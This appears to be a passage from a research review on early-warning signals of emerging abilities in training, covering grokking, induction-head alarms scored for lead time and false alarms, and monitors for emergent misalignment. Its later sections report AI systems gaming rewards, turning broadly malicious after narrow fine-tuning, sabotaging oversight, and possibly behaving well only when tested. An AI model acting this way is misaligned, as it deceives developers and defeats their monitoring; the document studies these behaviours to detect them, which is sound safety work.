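The scoring explanation is harder to apply to grokking and sparse parity. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition task, the answer is a single token, so *L* is 1 and *p*^*L* is just *p*. The test loss is already a continuous score, yet it stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while the excluded loss rose. A finer measure of the same outputs would not have helped much, because the memorised part of the network was distorting them.

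In sparse parity, a finer test could detect the progress, but it would need many more examples. Halfway to convergence in the idealised network with blocks of 100 bits, the error has fallen only from 0.4997 to 0.498. The relevant weights have doubled at that point, which an observer could see by comparing two checkpoints. To distinguish an error of 0.498 from guessing by two standard errors, a tester would need about 250,000 examples (a calculation, not a reported result), 30 times the 8,192 that Barak and colleagues used. A program can generate that many examples for sparse parity, but few hazardous skills have 250,000 test questions available.

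Even a smooth curve doesn't show when an ability becomes usable. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a ten-step task 60% of the time and a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. To complete the longer task half the time, it needs to get 99.3% of steps right. The developer therefore has to decide which task matters before the curve can serve as a warning. An ability can also be usable long before the visible jump. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, someone who can check its answers and try 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Repeated sampling measures the danger of this kind of misuse directly, so waiting for accuracy to jump would be a mistake.

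### What ordinary predictions show about the stage of training

Developers can also learn something about a model's behavioural phase without testing any particular ability. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but the researchers also trained models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. They measured the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, then tried to explain them with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context.

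Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation between words. Their relative weights divided training into the same three phases in every model:

| Phase | Weight on how common the word is | Weight on the preceding four words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply | At or slightly below zero |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off |

This test needs only the model's predictions and a table of word counts, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. It also recovers some of what the local learning coefficient (LLC) showed. The first two stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified from the LLC follow a similar order. The model first predicts from the current token, and later from common sequences of three and four tokens.

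The phases are of little use for predicting which abilities will follow. Small models also pass through all three, so a warning based on the start of the third phase would appear in every run, much like one based on the early collapse in effective rank. A more promising signal is the share of the predictions that the three quantities don't explain. It grew most in the largest Pythia models during the third phase, when those models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were starting to use more complex cues, but they didn't test whether the change comes before any particular jump.

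### When looking inside adds time

Finer behavioural tests are likely to be enough when a model can get parts of an answer right before the whole, or when guessing almost never works and a program can check many attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends trying a continuous score before searching for internal measures. This order also makes the comparison between them fair, because an internal measure should have to beat the best behavioural test available, which is usually not accuracy. Howe made this kind of comparison, testing a circuit alarm against a loss rule and an early ramp in behaviour.

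Internal measures can give an earlier warning when the test loss is flat, either because something else in the network hides a partly working circuit or because the improvement is too small to measure with a realistic number of questions. The clearest examples still come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. One signal from these examples, excluded loss, requires the finished network in its original form, so the other, the movement of the weights in sparse parity, is better evidence that an observer could get an earlier warning during training.

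## Forecasts scored for lead time and false alarms

None of the measures described so far has both a lead time and a false-alarm rate. The first attempts to forecast grokking aimed only to tell early whether a run would generalise at all.

### Early oscillations in the training loss

Grokking occurs only with some training settings, and finding them can mean training a network for thousands of steps with each one. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues wanted to reduce this computation. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five items, and noticed that the loss oscillated in runs that later generalised.

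The measure is the energy of these oscillations over the first 400 steps. A Fourier transform splits the loss curve into waves, and the energy is the sum of their squared sizes. With the average and slow trend removed, this is equivalent to summing the squared distance of the loss from its trend at every step. A loss that alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its trend therefore has 100 times the energy of one that alternates between 0.02 above and 0.02 below. The measure takes little extra computation because it needs only the training loss, which every developer already records, but it describes the network's outputs rather than its internals.

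In one run trained on half of all pairs, the network had memorised its training set by step 300 and reached full validation accuracy at about step 7,000. A reliable forecast at step 400 would have had a lead time of more than 6,000 steps. The evidence for reliability comes from pairs of maps covering combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In each pair, one map shows the early energy and the other shows validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues report that the maps look similar, but they set no alarm threshold, so they could not count misses or false alarms.

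The maps also don't show whether measuring the oscillations improves the forecast. The learning rate affects both how much the loss oscillates and whether the network generalises, so someone who knew only the settings might forecast just as well. A fairer test would compare runs with identical settings and different outcomes. Anyone repeating the work would also have to guess which filter was used, because the paper describes removing the slow components of the loss with a low-pass filter, which would keep them.

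The negative cases are uncertain too. To decide when to give up on a run, the researchers fitted a formula for the step at which networks generalise, given the share *r* of pairs used for training:

*t*₄ = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ · *r*^(−7.73) + 1,443.

They treated a run as a failure if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after this point. With *r* = 50 (the constants only make sense if *r* is a percentage), the formula gives about 1,520 steps, so the limit would be about 2,520. Their example that grokked at step 7,000 would then count as a failure. They acknowledge that a run they stopped might have generalised later. The maps use a longer limit of 10,000 steps, but they could also miss runs that generalise later.

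*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes another early signal of grokking. Training on batch A and then batch B leaves slightly different weights from training on B and then A, and the size of the difference depends on how curved the loss is. On two sequence tasks, one of which was tracking how deeply brackets are nested, this difference rose well before the network generalised. Howe complains that researchers publish such indicators without scoring them as forecasts on both runs where the ability appears and runs where it never does.

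### Howe's scoring rules

Howe's attempt needs the same caution as any single result. It is an unreviewed preprint by one author, and it tests only small networks, which are two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages and public models with at most about a billion parameters. The closest thing to an independent check is Xu's tracking of public models, which uses different measures. Howe did all the work on one consumer graphics card, so a direct replication would need little hardware.

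The preprint is more careful than most about what counts as success. Howe twice tried using half of a run's own maximum, found that outliers distorted it, and then settled on absolute performance levels. In the negative runs, Howe blocked an ability by either withholding the data that makes it worth learning or using an architecture that can't support it. Howe published each rule in a public code repository before training the runs that would test it. The time stamps make it harder to adjust a rule after seeing the results, although they come from Howe's own repository rather than an independent registry.

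Howe also listed in advance the results that would count as failures. Four of them occurred, three in the experiments on grokking.

### Grokking, where every forecaster failed

Howe collected 466 grokking runs and looked for a signal that could forecast generalisation with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. No signal did so on the arithmetic tasks. Among the runs that did not generalise, the most troublesome were those in which the network settled into the wrong structure, because they gave stronger signals than the runs that were about to generalise.

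Two companion papers suggest how false alarms can happen. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), Howe changed the delay before grokking by adding a training objective that pulls together the internal representations of examples in the same group. If the groups match the structure of the task, the network has less left to learn. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe grouped numbers into bands by size, which is orderly and easy to learn but useless for the task. Only 1 of 15 networks grokked, compared with 0 of 20 trained with random groups. Networks trained on the size bands still build an organised representation, so a measure that responds to organisation in general would give a false alarm for most of them.

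A second problem was that the thresholds Howe fitted in one domain did not work in another. The runs included handwritten digits as well as arithmetic, and networks grok the digits under the unusual conditions that Liu and colleagues introduced, with very large starting weights. The same threshold was therefore unlikely to suit both.

The third failure was a probe that needed no labels. It looked promising at first, but in a confirmation test on fresh runs, Howe found that it had been detecting the intervention used to change the grokking delay rather than the approach of generalisation. People wouldn't use this intervention on a run they only wanted to monitor, so the probe was useless as a warning. Without the fresh runs, the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

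In one experiment, Howe had only one negative run for checking thresholds against the false-alarm limit. Any threshold just above that run's highest reading met the limit, so the limit provided almost no protection against false alarms. Howe now requires a minimum number of negative runs.

### The previous-token head as an alarm

Howe had more success with induction heads, using as the alarm the previous-token head that they usually depend on. The training text was an artificial language in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token, except in repeated passages, which make induction useful.

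Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings but different random seeds. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The networks set off the alarm in almost the same order as they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means identical order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of training.

A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well and requires no knowledge of the circuit. But Howe chose the most favourable version of that rule, and its lead of only 50 steps makes it a nowcast. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* similarly reports a median lead of zero for its alarm in 24 runs with both an alarm and an event.

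To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe measured the gap between alarm and event on some of the runs and chose a range wide enough to contain at least 90% of future gaps (a conformal interval). The resulting forecast was that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It appeared within that interval in all 15 runs held back from the fitting. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on two new configurations.

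| Test | Events inside the forecast interval | Rank correlation | Median lead in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network and fewer repeats in the text | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language, original network | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 987.5 | 0 of 3 |

The alarm came before the event in all 20 runs. These are good results for a rule that Howe could no longer adjust, but the samples are small. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true coverage as low as 74%, and nine out of ten with one as low as 61%.

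### Comparison with a constant guess

In the 30 original runs, induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An observer who had seen a few earlier runs could have guessed the midpoint, step 6,525, at step 0 of every run, long before any alarm. The guess would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, about 13% of the time to the event. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to training settings is a more general version of this idea.

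Even the median lead of 975 steps is easy to match. An alarm set for step 5,550 in every run would have given between 100 and 1,850 steps of warning, and 975 for a run in the middle of the range.

The previous-token alarm still does better in two ways. Its forecast interval is 300 steps wide, while a constant interval that covers every event would have to be 1,750 steps wide, nearly six times as much. And the clock would go off in every negative run that lasted long enough, while the previous-token alarm stayed silent in the negative runs of the original experiment. (These comparisons are calculations from the range of event times. Howe does not report them.)

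So the internal signal contains information about individual runs, but it adds only modestly to the forecast in this experiment because the runs were so alike. It could add more where timing varies widely, as in the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Guessing the same time for every run would work poorly there, but nobody has scored the previous-token alarm on those runs.

### A language designed to cause false alarms

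The first artificial language made the test too easy. The next token depended only on the current one, so attending to the previous token helped a network only as part of an induction circuit. Previous-token attention was therefore a nearly perfect sign that induction would follow.

Howe then designed a language in which the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction, because it determines which of two sets of probabilities applies to the next token. If the current token is B, C might be likely to follow when the token before B was of one type, and D when it was of the other. A previous-token head could now improve prediction in every network, including those that could never form an induction head. Howe took three attempts to get the difficulty right. One earlier version was impossible to learn, so attending to the previous token did not help, and another was so rich that induction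 did not appear within the planned training time.

Howe trained ten networks in which induction was blocked, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this failure and built the language to produce it, which made this a much more informative test than another configuration like the first.

A graded test of behaviour, which gives partial credit as the ability develops, had also failed on its own, briefly going off too early in 2 of 10 runs that learned induction. To fix these failures, Howe combined the test with the previous-token score. The combined rule gives an alarm only when both are above their thresholds at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in ten blocked runs of the original language. It put the ten runs that learned induction in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

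This longer lead probably comes more from the behavioural test than from the circuit signal. The combined alarm can't go off until both signals are high. In this language, previous-token heads form early because they help with ordinary prediction, so in most runs the behavioural signal would have been the later of the two and would have set the timing. The circuit signal would then mainly filter out the behavioural test's false alarms. The behavioural ramp can also work alone if the alarm waits longer. A rule based on the early rise of the induction score had a lead of 550 steps, a rank correlation of 0.988 and no false alarms.

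Howe concludes that alarms have to be built from the mechanism behind the ability. General signals failed on grokking, fitted thresholds did not transfer, and only alarms that combined parts of a known mechanism kept working when conditions changed. Clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues give this conclusion some independent support, because the plateau remained even with perfect previous-token attention. An alarm that detects one necessary component therefore also needs evidence about the ability's other requirements.

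But Howe's conclusion rests on a comparison that changed both the task and the type of signal. The general signals failed on grokking, and the mechanistic alarm succeeded on induction. Induction is also the only ability on which the mechanistic alarm has worked, and researchers had understood how induction works years earlier. The conclusion offers little immediate help with an ability nobody has reverse-engineered.

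### Why the alarm comes at 84% of the way

A gap of about 975 steps persisted through the first two changes of configuration, and Howe tested two explanations for it. If the gap were a fixed amount of training data, halving the batch size would double it in steps, and halving the learning rate would have no effect. If it depended on the total distance the optimiser could move the weights, only the learning rate would matter. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Neither explanation fitted these results, and this was the fourth of the listed failures.

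Looking back over 80 runs, Howe then noticed that the gap grew in proportion to the whole journey. The alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%, although event times varied by a factor of three. The forecast is therefore

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step,

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step.

For example, an alarm at step 4,000 gives a forecast of step 4,760, with an interval from 4,440 to 5,440, so the expected lead is 760 steps. In a slower run, an alarm at step 12,000 gives a forecast of step 14,280, with an interval from 13,320 to 16,320. The earlier fixed rule would have placed the second event too early, between steps 12,825 and 13,125.

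Howe found this pattern after the fact and therefore tested it by keeping the interval unchanged and training five new networks at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new negative runs produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but five out of five would still happen one time in twenty if the interval were right for only 55% of runs.

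The multiplicative rule is more general than the fixed rule but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,550, its interval is nearly 1,390 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule and 1,750 for the constant guess. Within the original configuration, it therefore adds little to a guess based on when earlier networks learned induction. It is useful when the settings change, because the constant guess would then be badly wrong.

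Howe doesn't know why the fraction is 84% and suggests that different things the network could learn compete for the gradient. One would expect a constant fraction whenever a change of settings mostly stretches the time axis. In the idealised parity network, for example, the relevant weights follow *w* = 1/(1 − *t*). An alarm at *w* = 4 would come at *t* = 0.75 and an event at *w* = 10 at *t* = 0.90, so the alarm would come 83% of the way to the event. Training at half the speed would double both times and leave the fraction unchanged. The exact fraction would depend on the threshold, and an alarm at *w* = 2 would come only 56% of the way. It is more surprising that the fraction stayed so similar when Howe changed the language, which alters what the network has to learn.

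### Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Howe also examined saved checkpoints of three public model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. The previous-token signal came before induction in each family. The clearest case is OLMo-2 after a billion training tokens, when the previous-token head had formed but induction was still absent. A single checkpoint shows both facts, so the order doesn't depend on guessing what happened between checkpoints.

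The measured length of the lead does depend on checkpoint spacing. According to a copy of Pythia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers saved checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, then every 1,000 steps. If the previous-token head first appears at the checkpoint for step 512 and induction at the one for step 1,000, the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to 744 steps. Both of Howe's predictions about Pythia were wrong. The previous-token head formed earlier than expected, and the ordinary loss was a stronger competitor than expected. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model later lost its induction ability, and an alarm designed only to detect new abilities would miss this.

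All of these models eventually learned induction, so they provide no evidence about false alarms. Natural text probably resembles the second artificial language more than the first. In many common phrases, such as "as well as", the previous token helps predict the next one, so training favours previous-token heads whether or not the model will develop induction.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the same kinds of heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In OLMo, three induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens, but previous-token heads reached Xu's milestone of 30 only at 117 billion. In the other two models, both milestones came at the same checkpoint. The apparent conflict with Howe's results is mostly due to Xu's definition, since an induction circuit can work with one previous-token head. OLMoE's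 earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had both kinds of head, so we can't tell from the public files which kind formed first.

Xu proposes an earlier sign, the participation ratio, which resembles effective rank but describes the outputs of a single head. In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score crossed the threshold only at 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a lead of about 12 times in tokens. But the previous checkpoint was at 1.07 billion, and given the gaps between checkpoints for both the rise and the crossing, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 47. The participation ratio also rises in heads with other functions, including those that mostly attend to the first token, so it can't show which ability will emerge.

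Another of Xu's results supports Howe's choice to score a type of head instead of following particular heads. The induction heads that formed first were often not those in the finished model, and the two sets shared only about a third of their combined members. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. A researcher who traced heads back from the finished model would have missed them and might have dated the ability too late.

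### What no false alarms in 33 runs can show

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 negative runs. If the true false-alarm rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³³, which falls to 5% when *p* is 8.7%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 9%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* applies the same kind of one-sided test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a finite number of failed attempts is also compatible with a low rate of success.

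The figure of 33 also doesn't belong to the simple previous-token alarm. Howe attributes it to the "correctly composed" alarm, and the 33 runs include the ten in which the simple alarm failed every time. The simple alarm would therefore have at least 10 false alarms in 33. The combined rule has separate results for ten blocked runs in each of the two languages, and these smaller groups give weaker guarantees:

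| Alarm and negative runs | False alarms | True rate compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly composed alarm, both languages | 0 of 33 | Up to 8.7% |
| Combined rule, ten runs in each language | 0 of 20 | Up to 14% |
| Combined rule, second language only | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Previous-token alarm alone, second language | 10 of 10 | At least 74% |

If natural language resembles the second artificial language, the third row is the most relevant to real text. That row allows a false-alarm rate of one in four.

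A false-alarm rate of 8.7% might be acceptable for one ability, but a developer worried about dangerous skills would want to watch many at once. With 300 alarms for abilities that are not going to appear, that rate would produce about 26 false alarms in a single training run, and a rate of 1% would still produce three. To expect no more than one, the developer needs a rate of about 0.33%. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes roughly 900 negative runs without a false alarm, and each alarm may need its own 900 runs if each ability has a different mechanism.

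Howe thinks a library of deliberately blocked runs is the most practical thing large developers could take from the work, but each run would be expensive at that scale. How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on what an alarm triggers. Developers may be able to afford twenty-six extra rounds of testing, in which case even a weakly tested alarm is worth having. But they could not afford to halt a large training run twenty-six times, and would soon start to ignore the alarms.

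## Evidence from large models and from unsafe behaviours

Howe's alarm has the best record of any internal signal so far, but it predicts a harmless ability in small networks. Developers most need warnings about models with billions of parameters and about behaviour they want to prevent. Some signals have appeared in larger models. Previous-token heads formed before induction in Pythia and OLMo, and effective rank collapsed long before a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned logical deduction. But the language-model studies of the LLC used networks with only about 3 million parameters.

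### Grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model whose layers each contain many small networks called experts. A router in each layer sends each token to a few of these experts. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the researchers compared the model's loss on samples of its training text with its accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly so that it could follow instructions.

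In each domain, accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a fair amount of training text, and mathematics and code required the most memorisation. Li and colleagues then paired groups of training samples with similar benchmark questions. In these pairs, accuracy rose sharply long after the training loss had levelled off, a pattern that closely resembles grokking.

Much of the leap comes from how the groups are defined. A question belongs to a group if the model answers it correctly from a certain checkpoint onwards and wrongly at the checkpoint just before. Accuracy on the group therefore goes from 0% to 100% between those two checkpoints, whatever happens inside the model. Random guessing would also produce such groups. On 10,000 four-option questions, a guessing model would get about 1,900 wrong at the second-to-last checkpoint and right at the last. (This figure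 follows from the definition and is not a reported result.) The accuracy curves for whole domains don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a delay.

The internal measures describe the routes that text takes through the experts. For each sample, the researchers listed the experts with most of the routing weight in every layer and joined the lists into one sequence. The first measure, edit distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's sequence into another's. For example, turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion. The second, pathway consistency, compares the experts chosen in neighbouring layers. After the loss had settled, different samples took more similar routes, and the routes became more consistent from layer to layer.

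Both measures correlated closely with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But Li and colleagues calculated these only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, which leaves out the period when a warning would have to appear. They also seem to have used very few checkpoints. The rank correlation for mathematics, 0.9487, is exactly what four checkpoints give if they are in perfect order apart from one tie. Over such a short period, anything that moves steadily in one direction, including the training step number, will correlate strongly with rising accuracy.

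The researchers also counted a sample as memorised only if its loss stayed close to its value at the final checkpoint, so nobody could have listed the memorised samples during training. A developer could replace this rule with one that uses only past checkpoints, and then use the routing measures to choose checkpoints for full testing. The measures would take little compute because they need no benchmark questions. It is still unknown whether they change before accuracy does.

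### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Sparse autoencoders offer a more specific signal. People can interpret many of their features, so a developer could in principle watch a worrying one grow. But the same feature is hard to recognise at the next checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint number their features differently. Matching features across checkpoints is error-prone, because even two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

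A crosscoder avoids the need to match features between checkpoints by fitting one dictionary of features to many checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), each checkpoint has its own weights for reading and writing the features, but all share the same list of features. The length of a feature's writing vector indicates how strongly the model uses it at that checkpoint. If the lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the feature formed mostly between the second and third. *Learning to Read Out* applies this method to the unembedding, the table of weights that converts a model's last activations into a logit for each token.

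Used this way, a crosscoder can measure progress only in hindsight, because the later checkpoints that help define the feature don't exist yet at the second checkpoint in the example. A developer could refit the dictionary whenever a new checkpoint arrives, but the features might differ between fits, which would bring back the problem of matching them.

Barez and colleagues cite two clearer examples from language models, in which attention patterns changed before behaviour did. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to fill in missing words. Attention heads began to attend to grammatically related words before the models improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this pattern delayed the improvement, which suggests that the order is not a coincidence. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that the attention circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on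 a plateau. Barez and colleagues take these results as evidence that lead time can exist, but they say early-warning signals still need tests in which researchers make the forecast before they know the outcome.

### Narrow training that makes a model broadly harmful

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions, at 20% on eight selected ones and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Innocuous-Seeming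 Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) records that other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks.

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for early warning because the change takes hundreds of steps instead of billions of tokens. Researchers can therefore repeat it many times and use harmless data for the negative runs.

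Most of these experiments train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original model's weights fixed. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used an adapter of the simplest possible form and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. One possible internal sign of it is a turn in the path that the adapter's weights take during training. If *v*ₜ denotes these weights at step *t*, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

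*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ.

Suppose the weights are at (0, 0), then (1, 0), then (2, 0). From the middle point, the earlier and later points lie in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the path turns at a right angle and the cosine is 0.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B while training it alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. A peak appeared near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't correspond to a change in misalignment or recur in later phases. The path kept turning back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradient was no more reliable. One weakness is that they compared the peak in a run with a single adapter to misalignment rates from a run with adapters throughout the model, although they report similar oscillations in both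 set-ups. On this evidence, the turn doesn't consistently come before, with or after the change in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues also found that the behaviour itself is easy to misread. Misaligned models appeared to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further bad training, but most of this disappeared when the researchers made the good and bad answers similar in length. If details like answer length can change when the behaviour seems to shift, they will also change any lead time measured against that shift.

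### A monitor that reacts when the behaviour does

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* has the best evidence on timing, from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the researchers found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The harmlessness direction, for example, was the difference between the model's average activations when it was told to be safe and when it was told to ignore safety. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to four other datasets then used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

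In the 24 test runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The alarm is therefore mostly a concurrent signal, as the paper acknowledges. The order in the 16 runs is unknown because the alarm and the behaviour appeared within the same 10 steps.

The monitor is still good at recognising misalignment, and a comparison with other inputs shows that the choice of measure matters:

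| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The trait monitor wrongly flagged only five safe checkpoints. All five came from runs that later became misaligned, so they were early warnings if one counts runs instead of checkpoints. The monitor flagged none of the 12 runs that never became misaligned, but with so few runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. These runs were also easy to classify correctly, because all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences and the models' activations moved very little.

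A harder test used questions about extreme sports, where each question had a dangerous and a safe answer. Training on the safe answers moved one model's activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, so an alarm based on distance alone could easily mislead. The seven-direction monitor flagged less than 1% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, which is good evidence that it responds to harmful content and not just to fine-tuning.

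### Signs that appear while behavioural tests still look clean

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report what looks like a much earlier signal. The OpenAI group trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

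They then fine-tuned separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the proportion of bad ones. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This lead is measured in the proportion of bad data, not in training steps. A model trained on 5% bad examples doesn't become one trained on 25% as training continues. The feature may have detected a harmful tendency in the 5% model that the 44 test questions failed to reveal, or it may have given a false alarm about a model that would behave well in use. Wang and colleagues see the result as a sign that such features could reveal problems earlier, but they would need a more sensitive test of behaviour to tell these two cases apart.

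In an independent single-author study of Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf found a signal at the first training step. He had the model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. For each of four topics, the differences in activations defined a persona subspace, a set of 4 directions out of 5,120. These subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model had a shared representation of reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning. Its presence can't serve as a warning, because every run has it from the start.

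The forecast instead uses a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. This margin can move well before behaviour does. In a hypothetical example, training raises the misaligned answer's log-probability from −60 to −55 and lowers the aligned answer's from −50 to −51. The margin rises from −10 to −4, but the aligned answer is still about 55 times as likely, so sampled answers would hardly change.

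Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the margin on each question. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes up to step 375. But they mostly showed which questions' margins would change, not which training data would make the model harmful. The first step on ordinary chat data pointed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code. At the end of training, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of free-form answers as misaligned for models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational framing, the opposite of the expected order. An alarm based on this signal would therefore be unlikely to separate harmful runs from harmless ones.

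He also measured how the loss grows along the persona directions in the weights. It grew as *x*², which is ordinary. Flatter growth, such as *x*⁴, would lower the LLC. Someone looking for unusually flat directions to find where a model can easily turn harmful would therefore have missed these.

### Reinforcement learning and models that recognise tests

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Abahana and colleagues (2026) compared successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They counted a change as reward hacking if the reward stayed high while the quality for human users fell. A model fitted to training diagnostics, including the reward model's uncertainty, the drift in the trained model and the variety of its outputs, predicted future hacking with an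 AUC of 0.82. This means it would score a case that led to hacking above one that didn't 82% of the time.

Unlike most of the other results, this is a forecast made during training. But the diagnostics mostly concern the reward model and the outputs rather than a mechanism inside the network. An AUC also doesn't specify an alarm threshold or a lead time, so it can't show how many training steps a developer would have in which to respond.

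Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona feature in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The feature was more active than before this training, although the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other behavioural tests did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Comparing the model before and after training doesn't show whether the feature or the behaviour changed first.

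Wang and colleagues' experiments with o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, suggest that this reasoning could also give warning of misalignment. When they rewarded the model for incorrect answers, it became more misaligned as training went on, and it sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a "bad boy" or another persona. A developer could search for such passages at every checkpoint without understanding the network, but the researchers don't report whether the passages appeared before the misaligned answers.

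Internal measures would be most valuable if a model recognised tests and behaved well only during them, because even testing every checkpoint would then give false reassurance. Partly for this reason, the trait monitor reads activations on neutral prompts instead of judging the model's answers. But the researchers didn't test the monitor on models that recognise evaluations or have deliberately hidden behaviour, so it is unknown whether it would detect them.

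### What developers have published

Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could set an acceptable range for a signal in advance, measure the signal at each checkpoint, and intervene if it leaves that range. The developer could change the training data or return to an earlier checkpoint, for example, and would then test the model again. They write that studies have demonstrated individual steps, but that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale. There is therefore no public evidence of how well an internal alarm works in a frontier training run. Developers may do more than they publish. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of the gpt-oss models have not fully disclosed how they made them so resistant to fine-tuning.

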